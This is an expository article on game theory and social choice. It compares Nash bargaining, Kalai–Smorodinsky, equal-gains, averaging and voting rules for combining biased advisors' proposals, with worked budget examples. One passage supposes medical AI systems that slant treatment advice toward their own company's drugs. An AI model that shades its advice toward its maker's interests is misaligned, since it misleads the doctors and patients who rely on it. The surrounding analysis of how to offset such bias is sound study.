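# Combining the proposals of biased advisors: bargaining, averaging and voting

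## The problem: several biased advisors, one decision

Governments, firms and committees often make decisions using advice from several people who want slightly different things. A finance minister hears from three departments before setting a budget, and each wants a different figure. A doctor may consult several AI systems about a patient, each made by a company that sells drugs. Somebody then has to combine the advice into a single decision, for example by averaging the proposals, taking a vote or letting the advisors bargain.

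Social choice theory covers many of these methods. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes the field as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual inputs such as votes, preferences or judgments into collective outputs. The field usually studies groups that decide for themselves, so a good outcome is one that suits the members. With advisors, the decision has to be right for someone outside the group, and a result that pleases every advisor may still be bad for that person.

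The decision maker is the person or body that chooses the method and bears the consequences of the outcome. An advisor is a person or AI system that submits a proposal (a recommended outcome) and has its own stake in the matter or its own beliefs about the facts. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone, with higher numbers being better. A combination rule is a procedure that turns the advisors' proposals, beliefs or stated payoffs into one outcome. An advisor's report is whatever it submits under the rule.

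Three families of rule matter most here. The Nash bargaining rule assigns each advisor a disagreement payoff, which is what the advisor is assumed to get if there is no agreement. Among the outcomes that give every advisor at least its disagreement payoff, the rule chooses the one with the largest product of the advisors' gains over those payoffs. A weighted average multiplies each proposal, or each advisor's payoffs, by the advisor's share of influence and adds up the results, with shares that sum to one. Majority voting adopts the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, if there is one.

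### An example with three advisors

A decision maker has to choose a number between 0 and 100, such as the percentage of a budget that goes to a programme. Three advisors, A, B and C, have ideal points of 20, 60 and 90. Each gets a payoff of 100 minus the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, so A gets 100 if the outcome is 20 and 90 if it is 10 or 30. The decision maker's ideal point is 40, and their payoff falls with distance in the same way.

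| Outcome | A (ideal 20) | B (ideal 60) | C (ideal 90) | Decision maker (best point 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 55 | 65 | 95 | 65 | 85 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| 90 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 50 |

No combination rule takes the 40 as an input, and the decision maker may not know it. The lecturer in a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare class on strategic advice remarks that a decision maker who already knew the right decision would not need an advisor.

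The straight-line payoffs are a simplification that makes missing by 40 twice as bad as missing by 20. Economic models of advice often use the squared distance instead, which makes the larger miss four times as bad.

### Different objectives, different beliefs

A proposes 20 and the decision maker's best point is 40. Two quite different things could lie behind that gap.

An advisor may want a different outcome from the decision maker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model, in which a better-informed advisor sends a message to a decision maker, whose action determines the welfare of both. In a version taught at MIT, the advisor's ideal decision is always a fixed distance above the decision maker's. Similarly, two people on a central bank's staff may agree that a weak economy calls for lower interest rates, but if one always wants rates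 a little lower than the other does, better data will not resolve their disagreement.

Or A may want exactly what the decision maker wants and hold a different view of the facts. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, give the example of a general and her advisers who all hope to win a war at the lowest cost but disagree about the strength of the enemy, and so about how many troops to send. The same paper puts both kinds of bias into one formula. Let *s* be a piece of evidence and ρ the weight, between 0 and 1, that it deserves against prior belief; the more precise the evidence, the closer ρ is to 1. Let the decision maker's prior estimate be 0, the advisor's μ, and let *b* be the gap between their objectives. After seeing the evidence the decision maker would choose ρ*s*, and the advisor would like

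ρ*s* + (1 − ρ)μ + *b*.

The remaining disagreement is (1 − ρ)μ + *b*. The first term, which comes from belief, shrinks to zero as the evidence improves, while *b* stays the same.

Suppose the three advisors share the decision maker's objective, and 20, 60 and 90 are only their prior estimates. A measurement comes in at 40, and each advisor gives it a weight of 0.8. Their new estimates are 36, 44 and 50, so the spread falls from 70 points to 14. If the spread had come from different objectives, it would still be 70. From here on, the ideal points are fixed objectives unless a passage says it is treating them as beliefs.

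The two kinds of bias can be hard to tell apart from outside. Che and Kartik show that once advisors have evidence, one with a belief gap of μ has the same incentives to disclose or withhold it as one with an objective gap of (1 − ρ)μ. But the incentives differ earlier, when advisors decide how hard to look for evidence. Advisors who think the decision maker is mistaken expect evidence to persuade the decision maker, which gives them a reason to look for it that advisors who merely want a different outcome don't have.

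Real advisors will often have both biases at once. In *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, Weerahandi and Zidek (1981) present a theory of group decisions in which members may differ in their payoffs, their probabilities or both. They distinguish two remedies: aggregation, which pools the members' opinions into one, and compromise, which they think necessary when preferences diverge widely.

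### Shared bias

Biases of either kind may point in different directions or in the same one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults medical AI systems, each of which favours good treatment but also leans towards its own company's drugs. Every drug has one maker. If all the makers take part, one system's slant towards a drug is offset by the others' slants away from it, and the simple average of the systems' payoffs is the doctor's own payoff. But if every company also preferred prescribing some drug to prescribing none, averaging would not reduce that preference.

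A shared bias is an error or slant that all the advisors have in the same direction. The original three do not have one, since A's ideal point is below 40 and the other two are above it. If A's ideal point were 50 instead of 20, they would share a bias. The proposals would be 50, 60 and 90, all too high, and no average of them would be below 50. The advisors would still disagree by as much as 40 points, so open disagreement is poor evidence that errors will cancel.

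Extra advisors may then add little. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studied a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, and found no benefit in hearing both when their biases point the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture tended to err together, so a panel of such models is less varied than its size suggests.

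### Efficiency, averages, lotteries and equilibrium

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would be better for at least one advisor and worse for none. In the example, 10 is not efficient, because moving to 20 gives all three advisors another 10 points. Every outcome from 20 to 90 is efficient, because any move within that range makes A or C worse off. Efficiency is based only on the advisors' payoffs. The decision maker's payoff ranges from 50 to 100 across the efficient outcomes, so efficiency alone guarantees the decision maker only 50.

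The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The hull of the proposals 20, 60 and 90 is the interval from 20 to 90. One can also take the hull of the advisors' payoff functions, as Collina and colleagues do, and a decision maker can be inside one hull but outside the other. For example, 40 is in the hull of the proposals because it is halfway between 20 and 60, but no weighted average of the three advisors' payoff functions has its only peak at 40. The closest is an equal mix of A's and B's, which equals 80 everywhere from 20 to 60.

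A lottery picks the outcome at random, with agreed probabilities. A coin toss between 20 and 90 gives each of the three advisors 65 on average. The certain outcome 55 is better, because it gives A and C the same 65 and gives B 95. A lottery can be better when the payoffs have a different shape. Weerahandi and Zidek consider two statisticians whose best estimates are 0 and 100, and who attach almost no value to an answer far from their own. Since 50 is far from both estimates, both may prefer a coin toss between two answers near the extremes.

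An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no advisor gains by changing its own report alone. Suppose the decision maker adopts the plain average of the three reports. Honest reports average 56.7, but they are not an equilibrium, because C can report 100 instead of 90, which raises the average to 60, closer to C's ideal. A lone advisor is also tempted to exaggerate. In Sobel and Crawford's model, if the decision maker took the advisor's report at face value, the advisor would overstate the facts by exactly its bias. The decision maker therefore discounts the report, and in equilibrium the advisor reveals only a range that contains the truth.

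### Three senses of moving the outcome

A claim that one rule "makes a difference" can mean at least three things.

The reach of a rule is the set of outcomes it can produce from given proposals. If the proposals are 20, 60 and 90, a weighted average can produce any outcome from 20 to 90, depending on the advisors' weights. The middle-proposal rule puts the proposals in order and adopts the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half. It can produce only 20, 60 or 90, so it cannot produce 40 with any weights. Neither rule can produce 10.

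Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a related problem in which a designer gives copies of a single AI model different instructions and merges their answers, for example by taking the union or the intersection of several reading lists. They work out when merging yields an output that no instructions to a single copy could have produced. Some ways of merging never do, regardless of how well the designer can write instructions. The copies have no goals beyond those the designer sets, so the result concerns only which outputs the designer can obtain.

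Response is how far the outcome changes when the decision maker alters the rule or its settings while the proposals stay the same. If the weights change from equal to 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, the weighted average of the honest proposals drops from 56.7 to 50. The middle-proposal rule does not respond to this change and still gives 60, though it can reach other outcomes. For example, it would give 20 if A held more than half the weight.

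Response after adaptation is how far the outcome changes once the advisors have adjusted their reports to the new rule. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) analyses weighted averages of this kind, with voters who each have one ideal point on a line, and proves that the equilibrium outcome is unique. Most voters in the model report one end of the scale or the other. With equal weights, our three advisors end up reporting 0, 80 and 100, and the outcome is 60. Under the new weights they report 0, 100 and 100, and the outcome is again 60. The new weights moved the honest average by almost seven points in the direction the decision maker would have wanted, but they don't change the outcome once the advisors have adjusted.

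Adaptation does not always undo a change. Raising A's weight to 0.6, with 0.2 each for B and C, lowers the equilibrium outcome from 60 to 40. Giving C a weight of 0.7 instead, with 0.15 each for A and B, raises it from 60 to 70. Both effects remain after the advisors adjust, so the weighted average can move the outcome in all three senses.

It may or may not move the outcome towards what the decision maker wants. With a best point of 40, the first of those changes gains the decision maker 20 points and the second loses 10. If the best point were 75 and the advisors' ideal points were unchanged, the first change would lose 20 points and the second would gain 10, yet every report would be the same. To choose between the changes, the decision maker needs to know something that the reports do not contain, such as which way each advisor leans and by how much.

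## The Nash bargaining rule with fixed disagreement payoffs

The Nash bargaining rule uses each advisor's payoff from every possible outcome and each advisor's disagreement payoff, whereas a weighted average of proposals uses only one number from each advisor. Here the disagreement payoffs are fixed, so no advisor can change them, and the decision maker knows everyone's true payoffs.

### The bargaining problem

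The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. The paper considers two people who could cooperate in more than one way to their mutual benefit, where neither can affect the other without the other's consent. It describes their situation with a feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs that some agreement would give them, and the pair of payoffs they get without an agreement. The same description works for any number of people.

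Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who together own nine small objects and have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up objects worth 8 to him and receives objects worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up objects worth 4 to him and receives objects worth 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher product.

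An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one person can bring about disagreement alone (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). Nash also assumed that the feasible set is convex, meaning that if two combinations of payoffs are feasible, so is every weighted average of them. Lotteries justify this assumption, since a coin toss between two agreements gives each person the average of the two payoffs. In the budget example, lotteries add nothing, because no advisor prefers a lottery to getting its average outcome for certain.

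Nash meant the rule as a prediction of what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would get. Kıbrıs describes how it can also be read as a recommendation, like one an arbitrator might make. A decision maker who applies the rule to the advisors' payoffs is using it as a recommendation, and the advisors don't need to negotiate.

### Nash's axioms

Nash listed properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should have, and showed that only one rule has them all. Kıbrıs's presentation has four axioms.

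The chosen outcome must be Pareto-efficient, which in the budget example rules out anything below 20 or above 90. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that replacing this axiom with the requirement that bargainers do better than under disagreement yields the same rule.

Symmetry requires that bargainers gain equally if swapping their positions would leave the feasible set and the disagreement payoffs unchanged. This forbids favouring an advisor for any reason that does not show up in the payoffs, such as seniority or a good track record.

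Scale invariance means that the outcome must not change if we multiply all of one advisor's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, by a positive number or add a constant to them. This is like switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Larger numbers therefore can't give an advisor more influence, and the rule can't compare how much two advisors care.

The last axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some of the outcomes the rule did not pick become unavailable while the disagreement payoffs stay the same, the rule must still pick the same outcome. For example, if it picks 30 when every number is available, it must still pick 30 after a law caps the programme's share at 50. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence", because the usual name presupposes that the lost options were irrelevant.

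Nash's set-up also uses only payoffs as input, so two problems with the same feasible set and the same disagreement payoffs get the same answer, however else they differ. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restated Nash's axioms in terms of economic outcomes instead of payoffs, and needed an extra axiom to recover the result.

### Why the axioms lead to a product

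Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be advisor *i*'s payoff from outcome *x*, and *d*ᵢ its disagreement payoff. The product that the Nash bargaining rule maximises is then

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ).

It is easy to check that this rule satisfies the four axioms, but harder to show that no other rule does. Nash's argument for two people goes as follows.

1. Find the feasible point with the largest product of gains. Rescale both people's payoffs so that disagreement is (0, 0) and this point is (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this.
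2. No feasible point now has payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole straight line from (1, 1) to that point feasible, and the points on it just beyond (1, 1) would have a product above 1. But 1 is the largest product there is.
3. Draw a large symmetric region that contains the feasible set and has the line where payoffs add up to 2 as its upper edge. If this region were the feasible set, symmetry would require equal payoffs and efficiency would require a sum of 2, so the answer would be (1, 1).
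4. Remove the points that are not really feasible. Since (1, 1) is still there, independence makes it the answer to the original problem.

A different argument, from *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025), explains more clearly why the rule multiplies gains. It uses the logarithms of the gains. Multiplying an advisor's gains by 10 adds a constant to their logarithms, so a rule that doesn't depend on scale can depend only on differences between logarithms. The only such rules that also satisfy efficiency, a continuity condition and a version of independence are those that maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms. With equal weights, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product of the gains.

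The weights need not be equal. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped the symmetry axiom, kept the others, and found that the remaining rules maximise

α₁ log(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) + … + αₙ log(*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ),

where the bargaining weights α are not negative and add up to one. Suppose that only A and C are advising, with ideal points of 20 and 90 and disagreement payoffs of 50 and 0. Between 20 and 70, A's gain is 70 − *x* and C's is 10 + *x*, so the two gains always add up to 80. With equal weights each advisor gains 40, and the outcome is 30. With weights of ¼ for A and ¾ for C, A gains 20, C gains 60 and the outcome is 50.

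Weerahandi and Zidek interpret the weights as the shares in which the advisors would divide a fixed total. They note that Kalai doesn't discuss how to choose the weights, and suggest that a group could settle them beforehand and that a member who doubted their own judgement might accept a small weight.

Kalai also showed that giving a bargainer more weight is equivalent to adding copies of that bargainer. Weights of ¼ and ¾ produce the same outcome as the equal-weight rule would if C were present three times. So a decision maker who consults three advisors with identical interests, and weights all advisors equally, triples the weight of that interest.

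Models of actual negotiation also offer some support for the rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reviews the most common one, in which people take turns making offers, and after each refusal there may be a small chance that the talks break down for good. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash outcome.

### The advisor who gains least counts most

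With equal weights, the rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains. Where the payoffs have no kinks, the derivative of that sum is zero at the maximum:

*u*₁′(*x*) / (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) + … + *u*ₙ′(*x*) / (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ) = 0.

A rule that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), has the condition

*w*₁*u*₁′(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ′(*x*) = 0.

The two conditions are the same if each advisor's weight is 1 divided by its gain. An extra point for an advisor that has gained 10 then counts ten times as much as an extra point for one that has gained 100. With Kalai's unequal weights αᵢ, advisor i's weight becomes αᵢ divided by its gain.

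In Bill and Jack's swap, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, which lowers the total of their payoffs. But Bill gains 12 from the whole swap and Jack gains 5, so the Nash rule counts each point as 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. The ball therefore counts as about 0.17 if Bill keeps it and 0.20 if Jack gets it. Each of the nine objects ends up with the person for whom it counts more.

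These weights also make the weighted gains equal, since any gain divided by itself is 1. The Nash outcome therefore has both the largest weighted total and equal weighted gains. Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* credits this link between the two aims to Lloyd Shapley's 1969 work.

With all three advisors and disagreement payoffs of 0, each advisor's gain equals its payoff. The product of the gains is 180,000 at 20, 320,000 at 40, 420,000 at 60 and 210,000 at 90. The maximum is at 60, B's ideal point. A prefers a lower number and has a weight of 1/60, or 0.0167, while C prefers a higher one and has a weight of 1/70, or 0.0143. B loses from a move in either direction, and its weight of 1/100, or 0.01, is larger than the 0.0024 difference between A's and C's weights, so the outcome stays at 60.

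If A's disagreement payoff rises to 50, the outcome changes. Between 20 and 60 the gains are 70 − *x*, 40 + *x* and 10 + *x*, and the condition becomes

1/(70 − *x*) = 1/(40 + *x*) + 1/(10 + *x*).

The solution is about 39.5. The gains are 30.5 for A, 79.5 for B and 49.5 for C, which makes the weights 0.0328, 0.0126 and 0.0202, so A's weight equals the sum of the other two. The proposals are still 20, 60 and 90, so a weighted average of them with fixed weights would not have moved. However, the outcome stays at 60 until A's disagreement payoff passes about 19, and only then begins to fall.

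The move from 60 to 39.5 raises a decision maker's payoff from 80 to 99.5 if their best point is 40, but lowers it from 85 to 64.5 if their best point is 75.

The decision maker could try to replace the bargaining by maximising a weighted sum of payoffs. Treutlein notes that for every efficient outcome, some weights make it a maximum of the sum. But it may not be the only maximum. With the weights just given, the sum is the same everywhere from 20 to 60, because A's loss from a higher number equals the weighted gains of B and C. The Nash rule gives only 39.5 because its weights change as the gains change.

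Weights chosen in advance may also leave someone worse off than disagreement. Treutlein gives an example with two agents who each get 0 if they don't compromise. Scaling their payoffs to vary equally and then maximising the sum gives one agent −1 and the other 3, so the first agent would do better to refuse. The Nash rule excludes that outcome because it considers only agreements that give each agent at least its disagreement payoff.

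### Changes of scale

Suppose A multiplies all its payoffs by ten, so that the outcome 20 is worth 1,000 instead of 100 and its disagreement payoff is 500 instead of 50. A's gain is then ten times as large at every outcome, and so is the product of the gains. The Nash outcome is therefore still 39.5. If A's disagreement payoff is 0, rescaling also leaves the outcome unchanged, at 60.

The outcome that maximises the plain sum of payoffs, by contrast, can change when payoffs are rescaled. On the original scale, the sum is largest at 60, where it is 230. On the new scale, it is 770 at 60 and 1,090 at 20, so the maximising outcome moves to A's ideal point. The Nash rule prevents an advisor from gaining by scaling up their payoffs, but only if the disagreement payoff is scaled in the same way. An advisor who misstates only the disagreement payoff can still move the outcome.

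Changing the shape of an advisor's payoffs can also change the Nash outcome. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union bargains with a candidate country over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The EU wants a low tariff, the candidate wants a high one, and both get 0 without a deal. If their payoffs are 1 − *t* and *t*, the Nash tariff is ½, and doubling all the EU's payoffs doesn't change it. But if the candidate's payoff is the square root of *t*, the tariff falls to ⅓. The square root makes the candidate risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain tariff to a gamble with the same average. A bargainer generally does better under the Nash rule when the other side becomes more risk-averse.

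Some people object to scale invariance. Weerahandi and Zidek repeat an example in which two people divide 100 chips, which one can cash in for $1 each and the other for $99 each. The Nash rule gives each person 50 chips, worth $50 to the first and $4,950 to the second. If the first person got 99 chips and the second got one, each would have $99. Anyone who calls this division fairer is comparing gains across people, which scale invariance does not allow.

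### Two rival rules

The equal-gains rule, which economists also call the egalitarian solution, is not scale invariant. It picks the best outcome in which everyone gains the same amount, so it would divide the chips 99 to 1.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps scale invariance but gives up independence. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives it for two people from its own four axioms. The rule first finds the most that each advisor could gain without pushing anyone below their disagreement payoff. It then picks the best outcome that gives every advisor the same fraction of their own maximum gain.

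When A and C have disagreement payoffs of 50 and 0, the Nash rule and the equal-gains rule both give an outcome of 30, where each advisor gains 40. The results are the same because each point A loses goes to C. A's largest possible gain is 50, at an outcome of 20, and C's is 80, at an outcome of 70, where A receives only its disagreement payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both advisors the same share of their largest possible gain, so (70 − *x*)/50 = (10 + *x*)/80 and the outcome *x* is about 39.2. A then gains 30.8 and C gains 49.2, about 62% of the maximum for each.

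| Rule | A and C | A and C, A's scale × 10 | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 30 | 30 | 39.5 |
| Equal gains | 30 | 62.7 | 30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

In the last column, B has a disagreement payoff of 0. No number gives all three advisors the same gain, so the equal-gains rule needs an extra assumption. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) defines a version that assumes advisors can throw payoff away. In this example, the rule then makes the smallest gain as large as possible. It chooses 30, where A and C each gain 40 and B gains 70, of which the rule ignores 30. Including B doesn't change the outcome under this rule, or under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with the same assumption, but it moves the outcome under the Nash rule from 30 to 39.5.

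The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome also depends on how an advisor's maximum gain is defined. Thomson describes a variant, the Kalai–Rosenthal solution, in which the maximum can come from an outcome the others would refuse. C's largest gain is then 100, at an outcome of 90, and the result for A and C rises to 43.3.

### Whether lost options should matter

Suppose a new law caps the programme's share at 50. Under the Nash rule, the outcome for A and C is still 30, because 30 is still available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the outcome falls from 39.2 to 33.6, because the most that C can gain drops from 80 to 60.

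Critics of independence think the second response is more reasonable. Thomson traces the objection to Luce and Raiffa in 1957, who argued that if the options that disappear favoured one person, perhaps the compromise should move against that person. Nash himself expressed some misgivings about the axiom in 1953. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (Dharan, Guru and Sun, 2023) gives a simple case in which two people rank three options in opposite orders. The middle option looks like a fair compromise. But if one person's favourite disappears, the middle option becomes that person's new favourite and the other's last choice, so it is no longer obvious why it should win.

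Nash defended this in 1950 by arguing that if two people agree 30 would be fair when every number is available, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue anything above 50. That promise puts them in the same position as the cap would, so 30 should be the answer under the cap too.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity axiom. For two advisors, it requires that if new options appear and the first advisor's best possible payoff stays the same, the second advisor must not end up worse off. The Nash rule violates this axiom. Suppose the disagreement payoffs are 0 and the two advisors can have payoffs of (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or any lottery over these. The Nash rule picks (75, 75). If (100, 70) becomes available, the Nash rule picks that instead, and the second advisor loses 5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise both payoffs from 75 to about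 77. Since only the Nash rule satisfies Nash's axioms, no rule can satisfy both them and monotonicity.

Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* offers a different reply. It accepts Ken Binmore's view that Nash's axioms do not make sense as criteria for fair arbitration, but argues that the rule itself is fair and can be justified without the independence axiom. It replaces that axiom with a principle from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, under which an arbitrator should not choose an outcome if both people would be better off under another feasible outcome with their payoffs swapped.

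The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can fail this test. In one of Mariotti's examples, it gives gains of 0.78 and 0.69 when gains of 0.73 and 0.80 are feasible. Swapping the feasible gains gives 0.80 and 0.73, which is better for both people. The Nash rule can't fail in this way, because swapping two gains doesn't change their product. Mariotti proves that it is the only scale-invariant rule that always passes. The test assumes that comparing payoffs across people is meaningful, even if the arbitrator can't measure them on a common scale.

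Treutlein favours another substitute for independence, an axiom by Terje Lensberg. It says that if some bargainers keep their payoffs and the rest renegotiate, the rest should reach the same result as before. Combined with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment, this axiom also leads to the Nash rule.

Independence has a practical advantage for a decision maker, whichever side is right about fairness. Removing an option under the Nash rule can change the result only if that option was the winner, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lets whoever draws up the list shift the result by removing extreme options that nobody expected to win.

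Nakada and Nakamura recently split independence into two parts and questioned the one that earlier critics mostly left alone. Suppose a rule accepts two outcomes, *a* and *b*, because neither is clearly better than the other. Then a third outcome, *c*, becomes available. It is clearly better than *a* but not clearly better or worse than *b*. It seems sensible to accept *b* and *c* and drop *a*, but the set-valued version of independence forbids this.

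A weaker axiom gives a family of "coarse" Nash rules, which may accept a range of outcomes. One kind rejects an outcome only if some other outcome is better under every set of bargaining weights that the decision maker considers reasonable. For A and C, if the reasonable weights for A run from 0.4 to 0.6, the rule accepts every outcome from 22 to 38. The decision maker can then use their own knowledge to choose within that range. If their best point is 40, they would choose 38.

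### A short list of proposals

So far the outcome could be any number. In practice, a decision maker may have to adopt one of the proposals unchanged, for example because each is a complete plan and they can't be blended. If the only options are 20, 60 and 90, and the disagreement payoffs are 0, the Nash outcome is still 60.

When A's disagreement payoff is 50, the product of the gains is 50 × 60 × 30 = 90,000 at 20 and 10 × 100 × 70 = 70,000 at 60, and A would refuse 90. The outcome is therefore 20, compared with 39.5 on the full range of numbers. The outcome also changes more abruptly with the list. As A's disagreement payoff rises from 0, the outcome stays at 60 until the payoff reaches about 46, then drops straight to 20.

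Without lotteries, a list of options is not a convex set, so Nash's original argument no longer applies and options may tie for the largest product. Xu and Yoshihara give an example with two people and possible gains of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), each of which has a product of 36. To break the tie, they divide each person's gain by the most that person could get and choose the option whose smaller fraction is largest, which is (6, 6). A coin toss between the other two options would give average gains of 6 and 8, which is at least as good for both people and has a product of 48.

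The symmetry axiom also needs changing, because if the only options are (1, 2) and (2, 1), the problem is symmetric but neither option gives equal gains. Xu and Yoshihara report that suitably restated axioms still lead to the Nash product on non-convex sets if the rule may return several outcomes. *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) provides results for finite lists. The rival rules are harder to apply to such lists, because a short list may contain no option with equal gains, or with equal fractions of the maximum gains.

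The Nash rule multiplies the advisors' gains, so it can't be used if they can only rank the options. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007) study this case for two bargainers in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* and find that only two rules, Unanimity Compromise and Rational Compromise, meet a basic set of requirements.

Lotteries make the feasible set convex again. With A's disagreement payoff at 50, the best lottery over the three proposals gives 60 a probability of about 49% and 20 a probability of about 51%. Its average is 39.5, and the advisors' average gains are 30.5, 79.5 and 49.5, the same as if they had agreed on 39.5. The advisors are therefore indifferent between the lottery and a certain 39.5, but a decision maker with a best point of 40 would get 99.5 from the certain outcome and only 80 from the lottery, whether it picks 60 or 20.

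## Setting the disagreement payoffs

The disagreement payoffs are the setting that most distinguishes the Nash bargaining rule from averaging and voting. They represent what would happen if the advisors failed to agree. A weighted average depends only on the proposals and the weights, and a majority vote depends only on how each advisor ranks the options.

### Raising one advisor's disagreement payoff

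The table shows what happens as A's disagreement payoff rises while B's and C's stay at 0.

| A's disagreement payoff | Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| 30 | 52.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 49.5 |
| 70 | 26.5 | 93.5 | 66.5 | 36.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 30 |

A does better in every row. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, showed that this holds generally for the Nash rule, provided that the feasible set and everyone else's disagreement payoffs stay the same. The advisor may not gain, however. For example, A's payoff stays at 60 until its disagreement payoff passes about 19. Bossert therefore requires only that the advisor "at least not lose", and notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules also meet this requirement.

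Raising A's disagreement payoff gives A more weight, because it makes A's gain smaller at every outcome and the rule gives more weight to an advisor with a smaller gain.

In the table, B and C lose when A gains, but Thomson found that other people sometimes gain too. Suppose C's disagreement payoff is 50 and the other two are 0, which gives an outcome of 71.4. If A's disagreement payoff then rises to 50, the outcome falls to 56.2. This is better for A and also closer to B's ideal point of 60, so B's payoff rises from 88.6 to 96.2. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that a stricter axiom, which requires everyone else to lose, leads to the equal-gains rule and its weighted versions when combined with some other conditions.

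Raising everyone's disagreement payoff may not change the outcome. With only A and C advising, and disagreement payoffs of 50 and 0, the outcome is 30 and each gains 40. If both disagreement payoffs go up by 20, each gain is halved and the outcome is still 30. In general, the Nash outcome doesn't change if the disagreement payoffs move part of the way towards the payoffs the advisors get from that outcome. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* derives the Nash rule with this property as the main axiom, without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives.

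### Fixed payoffs and a fixed fallback action

So far the disagreement payoffs have been numbers that somebody chose. In practice, people usually know the fallback action, which is what will be done if there is no agreement. In the tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs describes, the candidate country would keep its existing tariff and stay out of the European Union. The fallback action determines every advisor's disagreement payoff, so nobody can adjust one payoff without changing the others.

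Suppose that the programme gets no money if the advisors fail to agree, so the fallback action is 0. The disagreement payoffs are then 80 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. A will refuse anything above 40, because it would rather have 0. Between 20 and 40, A gains 40 − *x* and the other two each gain *x*, so the rule maximises

(40 − *x*) × *x* × *x*,

and the outcome is 26.7.

In this formula, the outcome is four thirds of the ideal point of A, the advisor whose ideal point is closest to the fallback. B's and C's ideal points do not affect it, because both advisors want a number much higher than the outcome, and each extra point is worth the same to them whether their ideal is 60 or 100.

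Raising the fallback can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Raising it from 0 to 10 lowers the outcome from 26.7 to 23.3, because A now gets 90 without an agreement and has less reason to compromise.

### Gridlock

Now suppose the fallback is 50, perhaps because that was last year's budget. The disagreement payoffs are 70 for A, 90 for B and 60 for C. A refuses any increase, and B and C refuse any cut, so the outcome stays at 50.

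The same thing happens whenever the fallback is Pareto-efficient, which in the example means anywhere from 20 to 90, because any change would hurt an advisor who can refuse it. Kıbrıs notes that the standard bargaining model excludes these cases by assuming that some agreement would make everyone better off than disagreement. Without that assumption, every acceptable outcome has a product of zero, so the budget stays at 50 because changing it requires consent, not because the formula selects it.

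Combining the decision with another one might help the advisors agree. Changing the bargaining weights doesn't help, since no weight makes an advisor accept a loss, and consulting more advisors can only add objections. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no questions and two parties who disagree about both. The first question is worth 19 points to one party and 1 point to the other, and the second question is the reverse. If the fallback goes against each party on the question it cares about most, neither will give way on either question alone. But if they settle both questions together, each can give up 1 point to gain 19.

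### What a shared bias does

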